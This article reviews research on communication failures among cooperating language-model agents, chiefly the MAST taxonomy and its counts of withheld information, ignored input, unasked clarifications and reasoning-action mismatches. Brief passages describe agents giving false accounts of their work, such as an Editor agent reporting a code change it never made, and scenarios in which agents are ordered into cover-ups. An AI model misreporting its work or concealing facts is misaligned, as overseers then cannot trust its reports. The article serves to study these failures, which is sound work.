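# Withheld information, ignored input and unasked clarifications between cooperating language-model agents

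## How agents exchange information and where the exchange breaks down

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages while working on one task. Developers build such systems for jobs that divide naturally, such as repairing a bug in a large program or running an errand that involves a user's email, phone and music player. Each agent then has only part of the information. For example, one agent has read a service's documentation and another has the user's password, and the errand fails unless each fact reaches the agent that needs it in time.

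The exchange of information between agents sometimes fails, even though they all work for the same user and none benefits from the failure. An agent may withhold a fact that another needs, ignore what another told it, act on an unclear instruction without asking, or do something that its stated reasoning does not support.

### Agents, contexts and traces

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that output into actions. The software runs the commands the model writes, such as a database query or a piece of code, and feeds the results back to the model as text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its starting instructions,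 the conversation since then, and its ability to act on its surroundings, for instance through tools. The definitions of the four failures described here come from that paper's list of 14 failure types, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

A model's context is the text it receives at each step. It contains the agent's instructions, messages from other agents, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier output, up to a maximum length. The model also has general knowledge from training, but that doesn't include anything that happened in the current run. If agent A reads that a server accepts only twelve-character passwords, agent B has no access to that fact until a message, a shared file or the scaffolding adds it to B's context. This is true even if A and B run on the same model, because the model processes a separate context for each agent.

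Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among other agents, called subagents, instructs them and collects their results. Reid and colleagues, who call subagents delegates, point out that they generally cannot see the full task. A subagent may therefore have no way to tell which of its findings matter to the rest of the task. The orchestrator knows the goal but sees only what each subagent reports about its work. Other systems have no orchestrator, and the agents talk to one another directly.

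A trace is the full record of one run, including its messages, reasoning text and tool calls. The traces that Cemri and colleagues collected average more than 15,000 lines. People read them because the failures are seldom obvious. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, classifies about 75% of its recorded failures as silent, meaning that the run finished without an error message and returned a plausible but useless answer.

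### The path of a fact

For a fact in one agent's context to help another agent, several things have to happen in order:

1. The first agent holds the fact.
2. Its reasoning picks the fact out as something the other agent needs.
3. It sends the fact in a message.
4. The message enters the other agent's context, and the model reads it.
5. The other agent gives the fact due weight in its reasoning.
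6. It acts as that reasoning implies.

An agent that lacks a fact can also ask for it. A good question can bring out the fact even when the agent holding it never noticed that it was needed.

In cases of *withheld information*, the first agent never sends the fact. MAST defines this as a failure to share important data or insights that an agent possesses and that could affect other agents' decisions. The definition doesn't specify why the agent fails to share. It may have worked out that the fact mattered and still left it out, or it may never have considered that another agent needed it. Reid and colleagues discuss the second case under "deficient theory of mind", meaning missing or wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do.

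*Ignored input* occurs when a message reaches the receiver's context but the receiver disregards it or fails to consider it adequately. Cemri and colleagues give an example in which agents review one another's answers. The agents had to work out how many hours of work remain for a painter who has finished 5 of 12 rooms, at 7 hours each. One agent correctly calculated 49 hours for the remaining 7 rooms, but then subtracted the 35 hours already worked, which the 49 already excluded, and answered 14. Another agent sent it the right answer, 49, with the steps. The first agent accused its peer of a calculation error, gave a "correct" calculation that also came to 49, and then gave 14 as its final answer.

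MAST describes *unasked clarification* as an inability to request more information when the data are unclear or incomplete, which can lead to a wrong action. In one run, the task was to give five stars to every song in a user's Spotify playlists. The agent in charge of Spotify requested an access token, a code that lets software into an account. The supervising agent looked for one among the user's stored passwords, and the run continued with the password in place of the token. No agent asked where tokens come from, though the question would have taken only one message.

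*Reasoning-action mismatch* is a discrepancy between an agent's reasoning and what it then does. It fits most obviously at the end of the path, where the receiver has understood the fact but acts inconsistently with it. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* that a fact could appear in a conversation and still never reach the matching field of either agent's records. Such a case is a mismatch if the agent's reasoning had taken the fact into account, and ignored input if it had not.

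A reasoning-action mismatch can also occur in the agent sending a message, where it is hard to distinguish from withheld information. In HyperAgent, a system for repairing software, a Planner directs a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs it. In a run on the code-checking tool pylint, the Navigator found the cause of a bug and wrote a correction. It sent the Planner the location of the relevant function and some code, but not the correction, and the Planner proposed to investigate how to change the error handling. Cemri and colleagues present this as a reasoning-action mismatch. In a run on the plotting library matplotlib, the Navigator devised a workaround and again sent the Planner only code, but they present this case as withheld information. They write that in another matplotlib run the Navigator proposed a solution internally and did not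 communicate it, yet they list that run under neither category.

Either label is defensible, since leaving something out of a message is an action that departs from the reasoning before it. But the boundary depends partly on the annotator, which makes any comparison of how common the two failures are uncertain too. In the workaround example, nobody had asked the Navigator for a solution, and Cemri and colleagues also mark the run as a breach of its role. An agent with a narrow role may have a useful idea without clear permission to share it.

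### The Phone Agent and the Supervisor

The clearest example of how these failures combine is a multi-agent system that Cemri and colleagues built on AppWorld, a test environment with working imitations of everyday services such as e-mail, a shop and a music player. Each service has its own agent, with instructions and documentation for that service alone. A Supervisor receives the user's task and talks to the service agents one at a time. It also holds the user's name, contact details and passwords, which the service agents need. Logging in therefore requires both the Supervisor and a service agent that knows which details its service asks for.

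In this run, the Phone Agent identified the required username format but did not tell the Supervisor. The login failed, the Supervisor did not ask what was wrong, and further attempts failed in the same way until the whole task failed.

Cemri and colleagues use the case to illustrate withheld information, and they add that the Supervisor also failed to seek clarification. So the event contains two failures, one on each side of the exchange. One sentence from the Phone Agent would probably have ended the trouble, and so would one question from the Supervisor. It makes little sense to argue over which omission was the real cause, because each did damage only in the presence of the other. For anyone counting failures this is awkward. An annotator who marks only the withholding misses half of what went wrong, while one who marks both has counted a single broken exchange twice. (MAST also has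 a type for needless repetition of steps, so a third mark would be arguable.)

The case also bears on how people instruct agents. The developers told the service agents to ask the Supervisor for clarification whenever they needed it. They describe no instruction for the Supervisor to question the service agents, or for the service agents to volunteer what they knew. The username format had to pass from a service agent to the Supervisor, which the instruction to ask for clarification did not cover.

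### Events that resemble the four failures

Cemri and colleagues warn that different causes can produce the same behaviour. When an agent acts without a fact it should have had, the cause may be neither another agent's silence nor its own neglect.

An agent may fail to use a message because the text has dropped out of its context. While fixing a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, HyperAgent's Executor found that its test code needed a package that was not installed, lightgbm, and used a substitute. Later it went back to lightgbm and reported the missing package to the Planner as an obstacle, as if it had never made the swap. MAST calls this loss of conversation history. If another agent's message disappears in the same way, the receiver has not ignored it in the sense used here, and the fix is to change how the system manages memory. To tell a lost message from an ignored one,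 an investigator needs the exact text that the model received at that step, because a log of who sent what to whom does not show what was still in the context.

An exchange can also fail because no agent has the missing fact. In another run, an agent had to solve a word problem about Monica's ribbon and gift bows, but the problem gave neither the amount of ribbon nor the size of a bow. The agent pointed this out several times, and its partner kept telling it to continue. Neither agent withheld anything, and the first had in effect asked the question that MAST's definition requires. The pair needed a way to stop or to go back to the user.

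A wrong fact can pass between agents even when every step of the exchange works. HyperAgent's Editor once reported a change to the web framework Flask that it had not made, and the Executor's test then failed because the change was missing. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an agent that could fetch web pages by script but claimed to have no access because its browser tool was switched off. They found that such a false report can spread until all the agents accept it and nobody tries again. Giving the report more attention would only have made matters worse, so ignored input has to be defined as failing to give a message due weight, not as failing to obey it.

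An agent may also misunderstand a message it receives. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it has stopped deteriorating. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout. The second agent's failure to ask what "stable" meant counts as an unasked clarification only if it had some reason to notice the ambiguity.

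Reid and colleagues place deliberate concealment under "mixed motives", where agents with partly conflicting objectives may withhold information to advance their own. Shekkizhar and colleagues study agents that act for different people or organisations, some of them rivals, and in some of their scenarios an agent receives orders for a cover-up in a private memo. They also report final documents that describe a file as "not provided" when an agent that nobody had contacted was holding it. They conclude that outsiders cannot distinguish such a false statement from deception unless someone audits the logs of what each agent's environment contained. Withholding information is a failure only where the agent was free to share it, and some agents have a duty not to. For example, a law firm's agent must not disclose privileged documents, and a payment agent must not give a card issuer's credentials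 to a merchant.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Labelled traces are records of runs in which a human or machine annotator has marked the failures. Because nobody staged these failures, the traces can show that agents withhold facts or skip questions during ordinary tasks, and roughly how often under a given definition. They are much weaker evidence about causes. Stanford AIMS Lab's page *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* presents 1,242 annotated traces and describes the labels as marking each of 14 failure types present or absent in each trace. These marks don't record which agent was at fault, how many times, or whether the failure affected the outcome, and Cemri and colleagues found failures in successful runs too. The marks also depend on the annotator. When *MAESTRO* had additional language models judge the same final answers against the same correct ones, their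 diagnoses of what had gone wrong could differ.

Controlled experiments remove much of this guesswork. The researchers decide which agent holds which fact, so they know what each agent had and what the others needed. In a hidden-profile task, for example, the facts that all members share favour a wrong option, while the pooled facts favour the right one. The researchers can then change one thing, such as the wording of an instruction, and attribute a change in the result to it. The weak point of these experiments is external validity. Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that is greedy in a stylised prisoner's dilemma would also be greedy in a real negotiation over resources, and the same doubt applies to an agent that withholds information in a puzzle built around sharing. Such experiments can show that a failure happens and what causes it, but not how often it occurs in systems that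 people use.

Trials of fixes compare a system before and after a change to its prompts, structure or training. They can show whether the change helps, but a better score does not reveal which failure the change reduced. A prompt that tells agents to share more, for example, may also lead them to check more. The results also depend on what the trial measures. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that ignored input and unasked clarification became less frequent after training, while the share of conversations marked for withheld information went from 18.5% to 18.7%. The paper separately counts how many designated private facts the agents disclosed, and it cautions that the count and the mark capture different aspects of sharing. An agent that discloses four facts out of five does well on the count, but a judge may still mark the conversation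 because the agent withheld the fifth.

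## The Berkeley study of annotated runs

MAST defines the four failures, and the study behind it also counts them. Cemri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, began without a list of failures. They read about 150 traces, wrote down what went wrong and turned their notes into 14 types. An LLM judge then did most of the counting, in a collection that grew to 1,642 traces. The counts deserve less trust than the definitions, because how accurately the judge detects any particular failure is largely unknown.

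### How the list of failures came about

The first traces came from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. The group used AG2, a framework for building conversations between agents, to run agents that solve mathematical word problems. The other two systems were HyperAgent and the group's own system on AppWorld. The group collected more than 30 traces from each system and chose tasks typical of its intended use rather than tasks designed to defeat it.

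The Berkeley researchers identified the failures using grounded theory, a social science method for deriving categories from the material itself. An annotator reads a trace, attaches a short description to each passage of interest, and compares each new description with the earlier ones. The annotator keeps reading traces until new ones no longer lead to new descriptions.

The group used six annotators and says each spent more than 20 hours on the work. If they divided the 150 traces among them, 20 hours each would allow 48 minutes per trace. At some 15,000 lines per trace, that is about five lines a second. They probably skimmed, which makes withheld information especially hard to find. An annotator who skims can still spot a repeated step or a wrong answer, but to notice an omission, they have to remember what one agent learned thousands of lines earlier and see that another agent now needs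 it.

Three annotators then tested whether the draft list meant the same thing to different people. In each of three rounds they independently labelled five new traces and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a failure. The correction matters because most failures are absent from most traces. Two annotators who each marked 15% of the boxes at random would still agree on about 75% of them, but their kappa would be zero.

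Kappa was 0.24 in the first round, which is weak agreement. The annotators rewrote definitions, split some types and merged or dropped others. They then reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The 0.88 in the paper's abstract equals the mean of these last two scores, so it appears to be based on ten traces.

Poor agreement in a first round is understandable. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which classifies failures from published papers and the code-sharing site GitHub, also started with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. But the Berkeley annotators spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, and an outsider using only the one-sentence definitions lacks that training.

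The good scores may also apply only partly to the final list. The human labels that the group released cover 19 traces and follow successive drafts with 18, 17, 17 and 14 types. The second and third rounds therefore seem to have tested drafts with 17 types, although the paper describes the list as final by the third round. If so, people applied the 14-type list only to the last four traces. These probably belong to a further test, with a kappa of 0.79, on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two general-purpose systems that had not been used in the earlier work.

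### The judge and the models it judged

The group used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as the judge for the remaining traces. Its prompt contained the definitions and some worked examples. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77 with the examples and 0.58 without them. Labelling a trace cost about $1.80 on average.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, covers 151 traces, and the second about 200. The third covers the 1,642 traces from seven systems, which Cemri and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. In all three versions, the judge labelled most of the traces.

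The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. All of these models are now old. CodeLlama dates from 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced their models several times since the study, so one cannot safely extrapolate from the counts to current agents.

MAST groups the four failures with two others, conversation reset and task derailment, under inter-agent misalignment. MetaGPT had substantially fewer inter-agent misalignment failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When both systems used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had fewer than ChatDev.

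### What the percentages measure

Cemri and colleagues report a percentage for each failure. The second column of figures below is arithmetic from the first.

| Failure | Version 2, share of labels | Version 2, implied number of labels | Version 3, share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unasked clarification | 11.65% | 70 | 6.80% |
| Withheld information | 1.66% | 10 | 0.85% |
| Ignored input | 0.17% | 1 | 1.90% |
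| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.98% | 84 | 13.2% |

These percentages are shares of all failure labels, not rates per run. They add up to 100 across the 14 types, which rates per run need not do, because one run can contain several failures. So 11.65% means that about one label in nine was for failing to ask a needed question, not that agents failed to ask one in about one run in nine.

The version 2 percentages are precise enough to infer the counts behind them. The smallest total that fits all 14 is 601 labels. With that total, withheld information received ten labels. Ignored input received only one, so its 0.17% share is weak evidence that agents rarely ignore one another.

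The 601 labels average about three per trace across roughly 200 traces. If each trace has at most one label of each type, as in the released data, then about 35% of runs had an unasked clarification, 5% had withheld information, 0.5% had ignored input and 42% had a mismatch. These rates are approximate because the paper gives the number of traces only as more than 200. But they are closer to what a developer wants to know than the published shares, and they make unasked clarification and mismatch look much more serious.

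Between the second and third versions, the share of withheld information halved and that of ignored input rose elevenfold. Neither change shows that agents behaved differently, because a failure's share falls whenever other failures are labeled more often, and the third version includes many more runs and a different mix of them. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on the work that agents pass to one another, leaves out MAST's frequencies for individual failures because they differ between revisions.

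The paper's text also contradicts its own table in at least one comparison. For AG2 with GPT-4o, the table lists 1.33 inter-agent failures per trace on grade-school word problems, 1.01 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1.21 on olympiad problems. The text describes the figure for word problems as much lower than the other two, but in the table it is the highest.

### Four hundred runs with open models

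Cemri and colleagues give the number of runs in which the judge found each failure, for ChatDev and MetaGPT with the two open models. The percentages below assume that the 400 runs are split evenly, with 100 for each combination of model and system.

| Failure | Qwen, 200 runs | CodeLlama, 200 runs | All 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unasked clarification | 5 (2.5%) | 31 (15.5%) | 36 (9%) |
| Withheld information | 0 | 2 (1%) | 2 (0.5%) |
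| Ignored input | 14 (7%) | 82 (41%) | 96 (24%) |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 36 (18%) | 111 (55.5%) | 147 (37%) |

The combined figures are a poor guide to either model, because CodeLlama, much the smaller of the two, accounts for 82 of the 96 runs with ignored input and nearly all the unasked clarifications. A developer choosing a model would find the separate figures for each more useful.

The system also matters a great deal for mismatch. With CodeLlama, the judge marked a mismatch in 93 ChatDev runs but only 18 MetaGPT runs. The system made almost no difference to unasked clarification, which the judge found in 17 ChatDev runs and 19 MetaGPT runs, even though ChatDev has a built-in device that encourages an agent to seek further details before it responds.

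Of all the counts, ignored input most clearly depends on the sample. The judge marked it once in all of version 2 and 96 times in these 400 runs. The released data include runs with both open models, so these runs may supply most of the ignored-input labels in version 3. Ninety-six is 1.9% of about 5,050 labels, which over 1,642 traces would be about three per trace, the same density as in version 2. The paper doesn't state the total, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, the elevenfold rise in ignored input came mainly from adding CodeLlama.

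Withheld information, by contrast, fell from roughly 5% of runs in version 2 to 0.5% here. CodeLlama is unlikely to share facts better than GPT-4o, but the choice of systems may partly explain the drop. The paper's labelled examples of withholding come from HyperAgent and AppWorld, where each agent reads code or documentation that the others have not seen. The agents in ChatDev and MetaGPT mostly work on the same program, so each probably has fewer private facts to withhold.

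The judge may also have missed cases, because one missing sentence is easy to overlook in a run with many other failures. CodeLlama's ChatDev runs received an average of eight failure labels each, out of a possible 14.

### The claim that withholding is fatal

The third version also compares successful and failed runs, using labels from a judge that did not know the outcomes. Cemri and colleagues conclude that withheld information appears almost exclusively in failed runs, and call it a critical bug that is highly likely to derail the task. If this were true, withholding would deserve attention even if it is rare.

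Withheld information appears in two failed runs, one from ChatDev (5.0% of its failures) and one from MetaGPT (5.6%), and in no successful runs. These counts are inferred from the reported percentages. ChatDev's are all multiples of 10 for successful runs and multiples of 5 for failed runs, which fits 10 successes and 20 failures and is consistent with the paper's statement that ChatDev solved a third of its 30 programming tasks. MetaGPT's percentages fit 12 successes and 18 failures.

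Most of the runs failed, so this could easily be chance. If one run in each system had been labelled at random, the probability that both were failures would have been 20/30 × 18/30, or 40%.

The other failure modes are no easier to interpret. The judge marked unasked clarification in 2 of the 22 successful runs and 2 of the 38 failed runs. The rate is higher among the successes, but that doesn't show that leaving questions unasked helps. Mismatch appears in 2 successful runs and 6 failed ones, and ignored input appears in no run.

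A run with several faults poses a further problem. The released data include a ChatDev run on these programming tasks that has the label for withheld information and at least eight others, among them the remaining three of the four failures. No count can establish which of these sank it. (That run also has a label for ignored input, while the published comparison has none for ChatDev. The two sets of labels may come from different passes of the judge.)

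A better test would change the suspected cause and run the system again. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, did this for other kinds of error. They restored a run to the point where an error occurred, then continued it once with the original step and once with a corrected one. In four of the seven combinations of system and task set they tried, the share of failed runs rescued was 23 to 46 percentage points higher with the corrected step than with the original.

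In the other three combinations, the correction brought no clear gain. In one of them, 42% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed without any correction. Without this control, a researcher would have credited the correction with that whole improvement. The same method would work for withheld information. A researcher would add the missing fact to the message, continue the run, and compare the result with a replay in which the fact is still missing.

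### How much the judge misses

With the worked examples, the judge matched 94% of the human decisions (accuracy). It found 77% of the failures that the humans marked (recall), and the humans had also marked 83% of the failures that it marked (precision).

Cemri and colleagues give these scores only for all failure types together. The scores are consistent with a very small test. If the judge made 85 decisions, found 10 of the 13 failures that humans had marked, and added 2 false ones, the result would match the published accuracy, recall, precision and kappa. Five traces checked against a 17-type draft of the list would produce 85 decisions. In the first version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues say the check used ten traces, which would double each count and leave the proportions unchanged.

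So the evidence for the judge's reliability comes from roughly 13 or 26 failures spread over 17 types, or one or two per type. They may have included no cases of withheld information. Even if the paper had reported recall for each type, the figures would have meant little. The test traces also came from the five original systems, so the scores may not hold for the chaotic CodeLlama runs.

High accuracy is easy to get on a rare failure. If agents withhold information in 5% of runs, a judge that never applies that label is right 95% of the time.

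In the reconstructed test, the judge marked a failure in 2 of the 72 cases where it was absent, a false-positive rate of just under 3%. At that rate, it would have marked withheld information in about 11 or 12 of the 400 open-model runs even if no agent had withheld anything, but it marked only two. The judge evidently uses this label much more sparingly than its pooled scores suggest, and there is little reason to expect the pooled recall of 77% to hold for this label either.

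No one knows how many cases the judge missed. Two correct marks would mean two or three real cases in 400 runs if the judge's recall were 77%, and ten if it were 20%. The true rate seems more likely to be above the published one than below it, because the judge has to notice something absent from the text. But this is a judgement about how hard the task is, which no one has measured.

### Checks by other researchers

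Two later papers provide some evidence on the question, but neither settles it. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies an agent that can consult a stronger model, and applies the MAST labels to the agent's failed runs. A human annotator and an automatic judge agreed about the main failure in 35 of 40 runs. They agreed on all 20 runs from two of the four set-ups, including the one where the agent worked without an advisor, and on 15 of the 20 runs from the other two. The samples are small and the check covers only the main failure in each run, so it provides little evidence about a failure that usually accompanies others.

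The same paper found many cases of ignored input in bug-repair tasks where the agent did not choose when to consult the advisor, far more than one label in 601. The difference makes sense because a system built around advice gives an agent constant opportunities to disregard it.

Huang and colleagues relabelled 1,048 of the MAST traces and labelled 780 new ones. As the judge they used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model than o1, to mark errors in individual steps rather than in whole runs. Errors that did not decide the outcome on their own appeared in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones, so finding an error in a trace is poor evidence that the run failed because of it.

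Two people then checked the newer judge's work on 45 traces. Both accepted 64 of the 73 errors they had both reviewed, and no error was rejected by both, but they found 21 errors that the judge had missed. The missed and disputed cases mainly involved evidence far apart in the trace, repeated signs of one underlying error, and unclear boundaries between an error and an intermediate step of the task. The judge was reliable about the errors it marked but weaker on failures like withheld information, where the evidence is nearly always far apart because one agent learns the fact at one point and another needs it later.

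Different judges also labeled errors differently, as they had in *MAESTRO*. Huang and colleagues had three more models label 90 traces. For about 31% of the errors that Gemini marked in those traces, at most one of the other three judges agreed.

This relabelling cannot be used to check MAST's counts for the four failures, because its scheme has no categories for withheld information, ignored input or unasked clarification. The closest example is an orchestrator that fails to recognise that another agent has already reached the right web page, and starts the search again. Huang and colleagues class this as a misunderstanding. Under MAST it would be ignored input if the other agent had reported its success, and withheld information otherwise.

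The relabelling casts doubt on how specific the mismatch label is. Huang and colleagues compare it to three of their own error types (wrong, unnecessary and incomplete actions), which together make up 48.5% of the errors they found. An agent that clicks on plain text when it meant to press a play button has taken a wrong action, but its reasoning may not contradict the click. If annotators apply the mismatch label as broadly as this comparison suggests, its large share in MAST includes many ordinary mistakes.

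Working in a team evidently does not by itself lead agents to correct each other much. Other agents repaired only 1.4% of the 3,044 errors, not counting the 9.8% repaired by an orchestrator or planner. Agents recovered from their own errors far more often.

### Where one label ends and another begins

Some of the disagreement over labels arises because the events are hard to classify. In two HyperAgent runs, one on pylint and one on matplotlib, the Navigator found a remedy but left it out of its message to the Planner. Cemri and colleagues labeled the pylint case a mismatch and the matplotlib case withheld information.

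In the pylint log, the Navigator's internal "Final Answer" contained corrected code that would replace a long technical error report with a short readable message. The next message in the log, to the Planner, omits this correction but includes a remark that a related method is probably in another file. Perhaps the model dropped the correction, or perhaps HyperAgent's software prompted it for a different kind of message. Neither label distinguishes these two cases, but a developer would need to, because the first calls for a change to the model or its instructions and the second for a change to the software.

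The matplotlib run has a second breakdown that was not labeled as ignored input. The Executor said at one point that its output was just an example, but the Planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the tests had passed. If the Executor's remark reached the Planner, this fits MAST's definition of ignored input.

Small errors like these could matter a great deal for a failure that has only one label in version 2. The paper's example of ignored input, the painter problem, comes from a peer-review system that is not among the seven in the data.

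Unasked clarification also overlaps with withholding. Cemri and colleagues apply the clarification label to the AppWorld run in which a Spotify password ended up in place of an access token. But the Spotify agent had its service's documentation, which presumably explains how to obtain a token. If so, that agent already had the information the Supervisor needed in its context, and the run is also a case of withheld information. The Phone Agent's failed login is similar. In their first version, Cemri and colleagues add that the agent used an e-mail address after reading that the username was a phone number, which looks like a mismatch too.

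Across the traces, some pairs of failure types with similar symptoms have correlations as high as 0.63, and Cemri and colleagues warn that an automatic annotator may confuse their causes. There is therefore good reason to trust the exact split among the four failures less than the finding that exchanges between agents often break down.

MAST also leaves out failures that waste only time or money. In another AppWorld run, the agents had to retrieve the first ten songs of a playlist. The orchestrator and the Spotify agent exchanged ten rounds of messages and retrieved one song in each, although the Spotify agent could have fetched all ten in a single action. Apparently the orchestrator didn't know this and the Spotify agent never mentioned it. The Spotify agent withheld useful information in the ordinary sense, but the run counts as inefficient, and the group deliberately excluded inefficiency.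 They report that such inefficiency can multiply the cost of a run by ten or more.

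## Other counts, from research systems and systems in use

The Berkeley counts don't show clearly how often agents ignore one another, and neither does a larger, newer collection. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,211 failed debates. Ignored input is either rare or dominant in these debates, depending on which of their categories one counts as ignoring input. There is less evidence for systems in use. Developers describe withheld facts and unasked questions in their own products but don't count them.

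### Failed debates

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Pitre and colleagues ran debates on 7,300 tasks from eight datasets covering financial calculation, medicine, general knowledge, ethics, programming, and questions that require combining several facts. Most teams had three, five or seven agents. The agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the leading commercial models.

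In most tasks outside programming, the agents first answered independently. From the second round on, each saw every other agent's previous answer, stated confidence and explanation. The debate ended when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator picked an answer. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 of the 7,300 tasks, and 3,211 of those debates had lasted more than one round.

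A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed debate, proposed three to eight short descriptions of what had gone wrong, and sorted these into categories. A second model helped subdivide the largest categories. One debate can have several labels.

Three people then annotated each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of the specific labels. When they chose labels from the list, their agreement was 0.73 (the labels they shared divided by all the labels they used). The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 against the agreed human labels, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect.

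These are good scores, but the F1 pools all the labels, so common ones dominate it. Poor information sharing, the closest category to withheld information, appears in 29 of the 3,211 debates (0.9%). A random sample of 200 debates would contain about two cases. As with the Berkeley judge, the check tests the labelling overall but hardly tests this label.

### Why a debate contains little withheld information

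MAST's 0.85% is a share of labels, unlike the 0.9%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Pitre and colleagues assigned about 15,000 labels, and poor information sharing makes up 0.2% of them.

The design of a debate explains most of this. Every agent receives the question, and the software passes everyone's answer and explanation to the rest of the team, so an agent doesn't have to decide whether to share them or with whom. It can still leave a fact out of its explanation, but it usually has few facts that the others lack.

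Some teams had assigned roles. An "evidence reader" might see the supporting documents while other agents had only the question and the conversation, so an agent could withhold something important. Two other categories probably contain such cases. One covers missing information or poor coordination caused by roles and access (393 debates, 12.2%). The other covers relevant tool results or evidence that agents ignored or did not share (300 debates, 9.3%). This second category combines ignored input with withheld information, and the published counts don't separate them. Adding all 300 debates to the 29 would put withheld information at about 10%, but the true figure is almost certainly lower.

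Detecting a rare failure also requires a large sample. If 0.9% of failed debates contain poor information sharing, a researcher who reads 50 of them has a 64% chance of finding none. Small studies that find no cases are therefore weak evidence that the failure doesn't occur.

No category is specific to unasked clarification. The closest, with 348 debates (10.8%), is weak oversight or poor questioning by a moderator or supervisor. That category also includes failures to demand checks or preserve corrections. In 98 debates (3.1%), agents interpreted the question or its terms differently. A clarifying question might have exposed the difference, but the label applies even if no agent had reason to ask one.

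### Where ignored input begins

Several of the categories could count as ignored input:

| Label | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence or reasoning ignored or weakly challenged | 156 | 4.9% |
| Useful correction, contradiction, test result or warning ignored | 494 | 15.4% |
| Correction ignored or weakly adopted | 697 | 21.7% |
| Wrong framing kept after a correction (includes the 697 above) | 1,993 | 62.1% |

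Pitre and colleagues class only the first of these as a communication failure and the others as failures of recovery. Readers will therefore conclude that agents rarely ignore each other if they look only at the communication results, and that agents do so almost constantly if they look only at the recovery results.

The boundary is arbitrary, as the painter problem shows. The Berkeley paper gives it as an example of ignored input, but on the newer list it would most naturally count as an ignored correction, which is a recovery failure.

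The 62.1% figure covers more than ignored input as defined here. It includes debates in which agents accepted a correction and later reversed it (379) and debates in which they patched the answer without checking whether the patch worked (222). In both cases the agents had responded to the message. The two labels that explicitly describe an ignored correction fit the definition better. They cover between 697 and 1,191 debates (22% to 37% of the failures), depending on how many debates have both labels. Some of the ignored corrections in these debates were test results or warnings that may have come from a tool rather than another agent.

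### Successful debates

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that took more than one round and ended with the right answer. In 91.2% of these they found at least one error, so an error in a debate says little about its outcome, as Huang and colleagues found for other kinds of run. Reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures, at 35%. Persistence in a wrong framing was not: it appeared in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. (The failure rates in this comparison leave out programming and adjust for the mix of datasets.)

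Communication errors were more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute the difference to their method. The model was asked to explain why the failed debates had failed, whereas for the successful ones it listed any errors it could support with a quotation, without knowing the outcome. Under the second prompt, it reported minor issues, such as weakly challenged reasoning, that it had passed over under the first. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps between the two groups.

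This explanation is plausible, but the different prompts could also have produced some of the large gaps. An annotator who knows that a debate failed can treat any rejected alternative as a missed correction, while one who doesn't know the outcome must first work out which side was wrong.

Another experiment in the same paper gives reason to doubt the link between premature consensus, meaning agreement without independent checking, and failure. To train a warning system, Pitre and colleagues paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect ones on the same questions, and a different model labelled all 304 without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates. In the earlier comparison, premature consensus appeared in 20% of successes and 71% of failures. The second experiment also used a stricter definition and matched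 the questions, so blind labelling may not account for the whole difference between the two results. But if the earlier contrast were real, some of it should still have appeared. The experiment did not include persistence in a wrong framing, so nobody knows how much of the gap between successes and failures on that measure would remain under the same conditions.

Labels for the paired debates also varied between runs. Two blind runs with nearly identical definitions agreed on whether a debate showed premature consensus in 81% of cases (kappa = 0.62).

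### Correct minorities

Comparing the agents' initial answers with the group's final answer depends less on an annotator's judgement. In 13.5% of all debates, including successful ones, a minority of one or more agents started with the right answer but the group finished with a wrong one. In 5.8%, a correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority. The group therefore got the answer right in about 30% of the debates where a minority started out right.

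That 30% is approximate. On the ethics questions, Pitre and colleagues count suppressed minorities in 28.75% of debates, but the initial majority was wrong and stayed wrong in only 26.25%, so at least some of the supposed minorities must have started out on the majority side.

Larger groups did worse by this measure. With three agents, correct minorities prevailed in 7.9% of debates and lost in 11.4%. With seven agents, they prevailed in 2.5% and lost in 17.7%.

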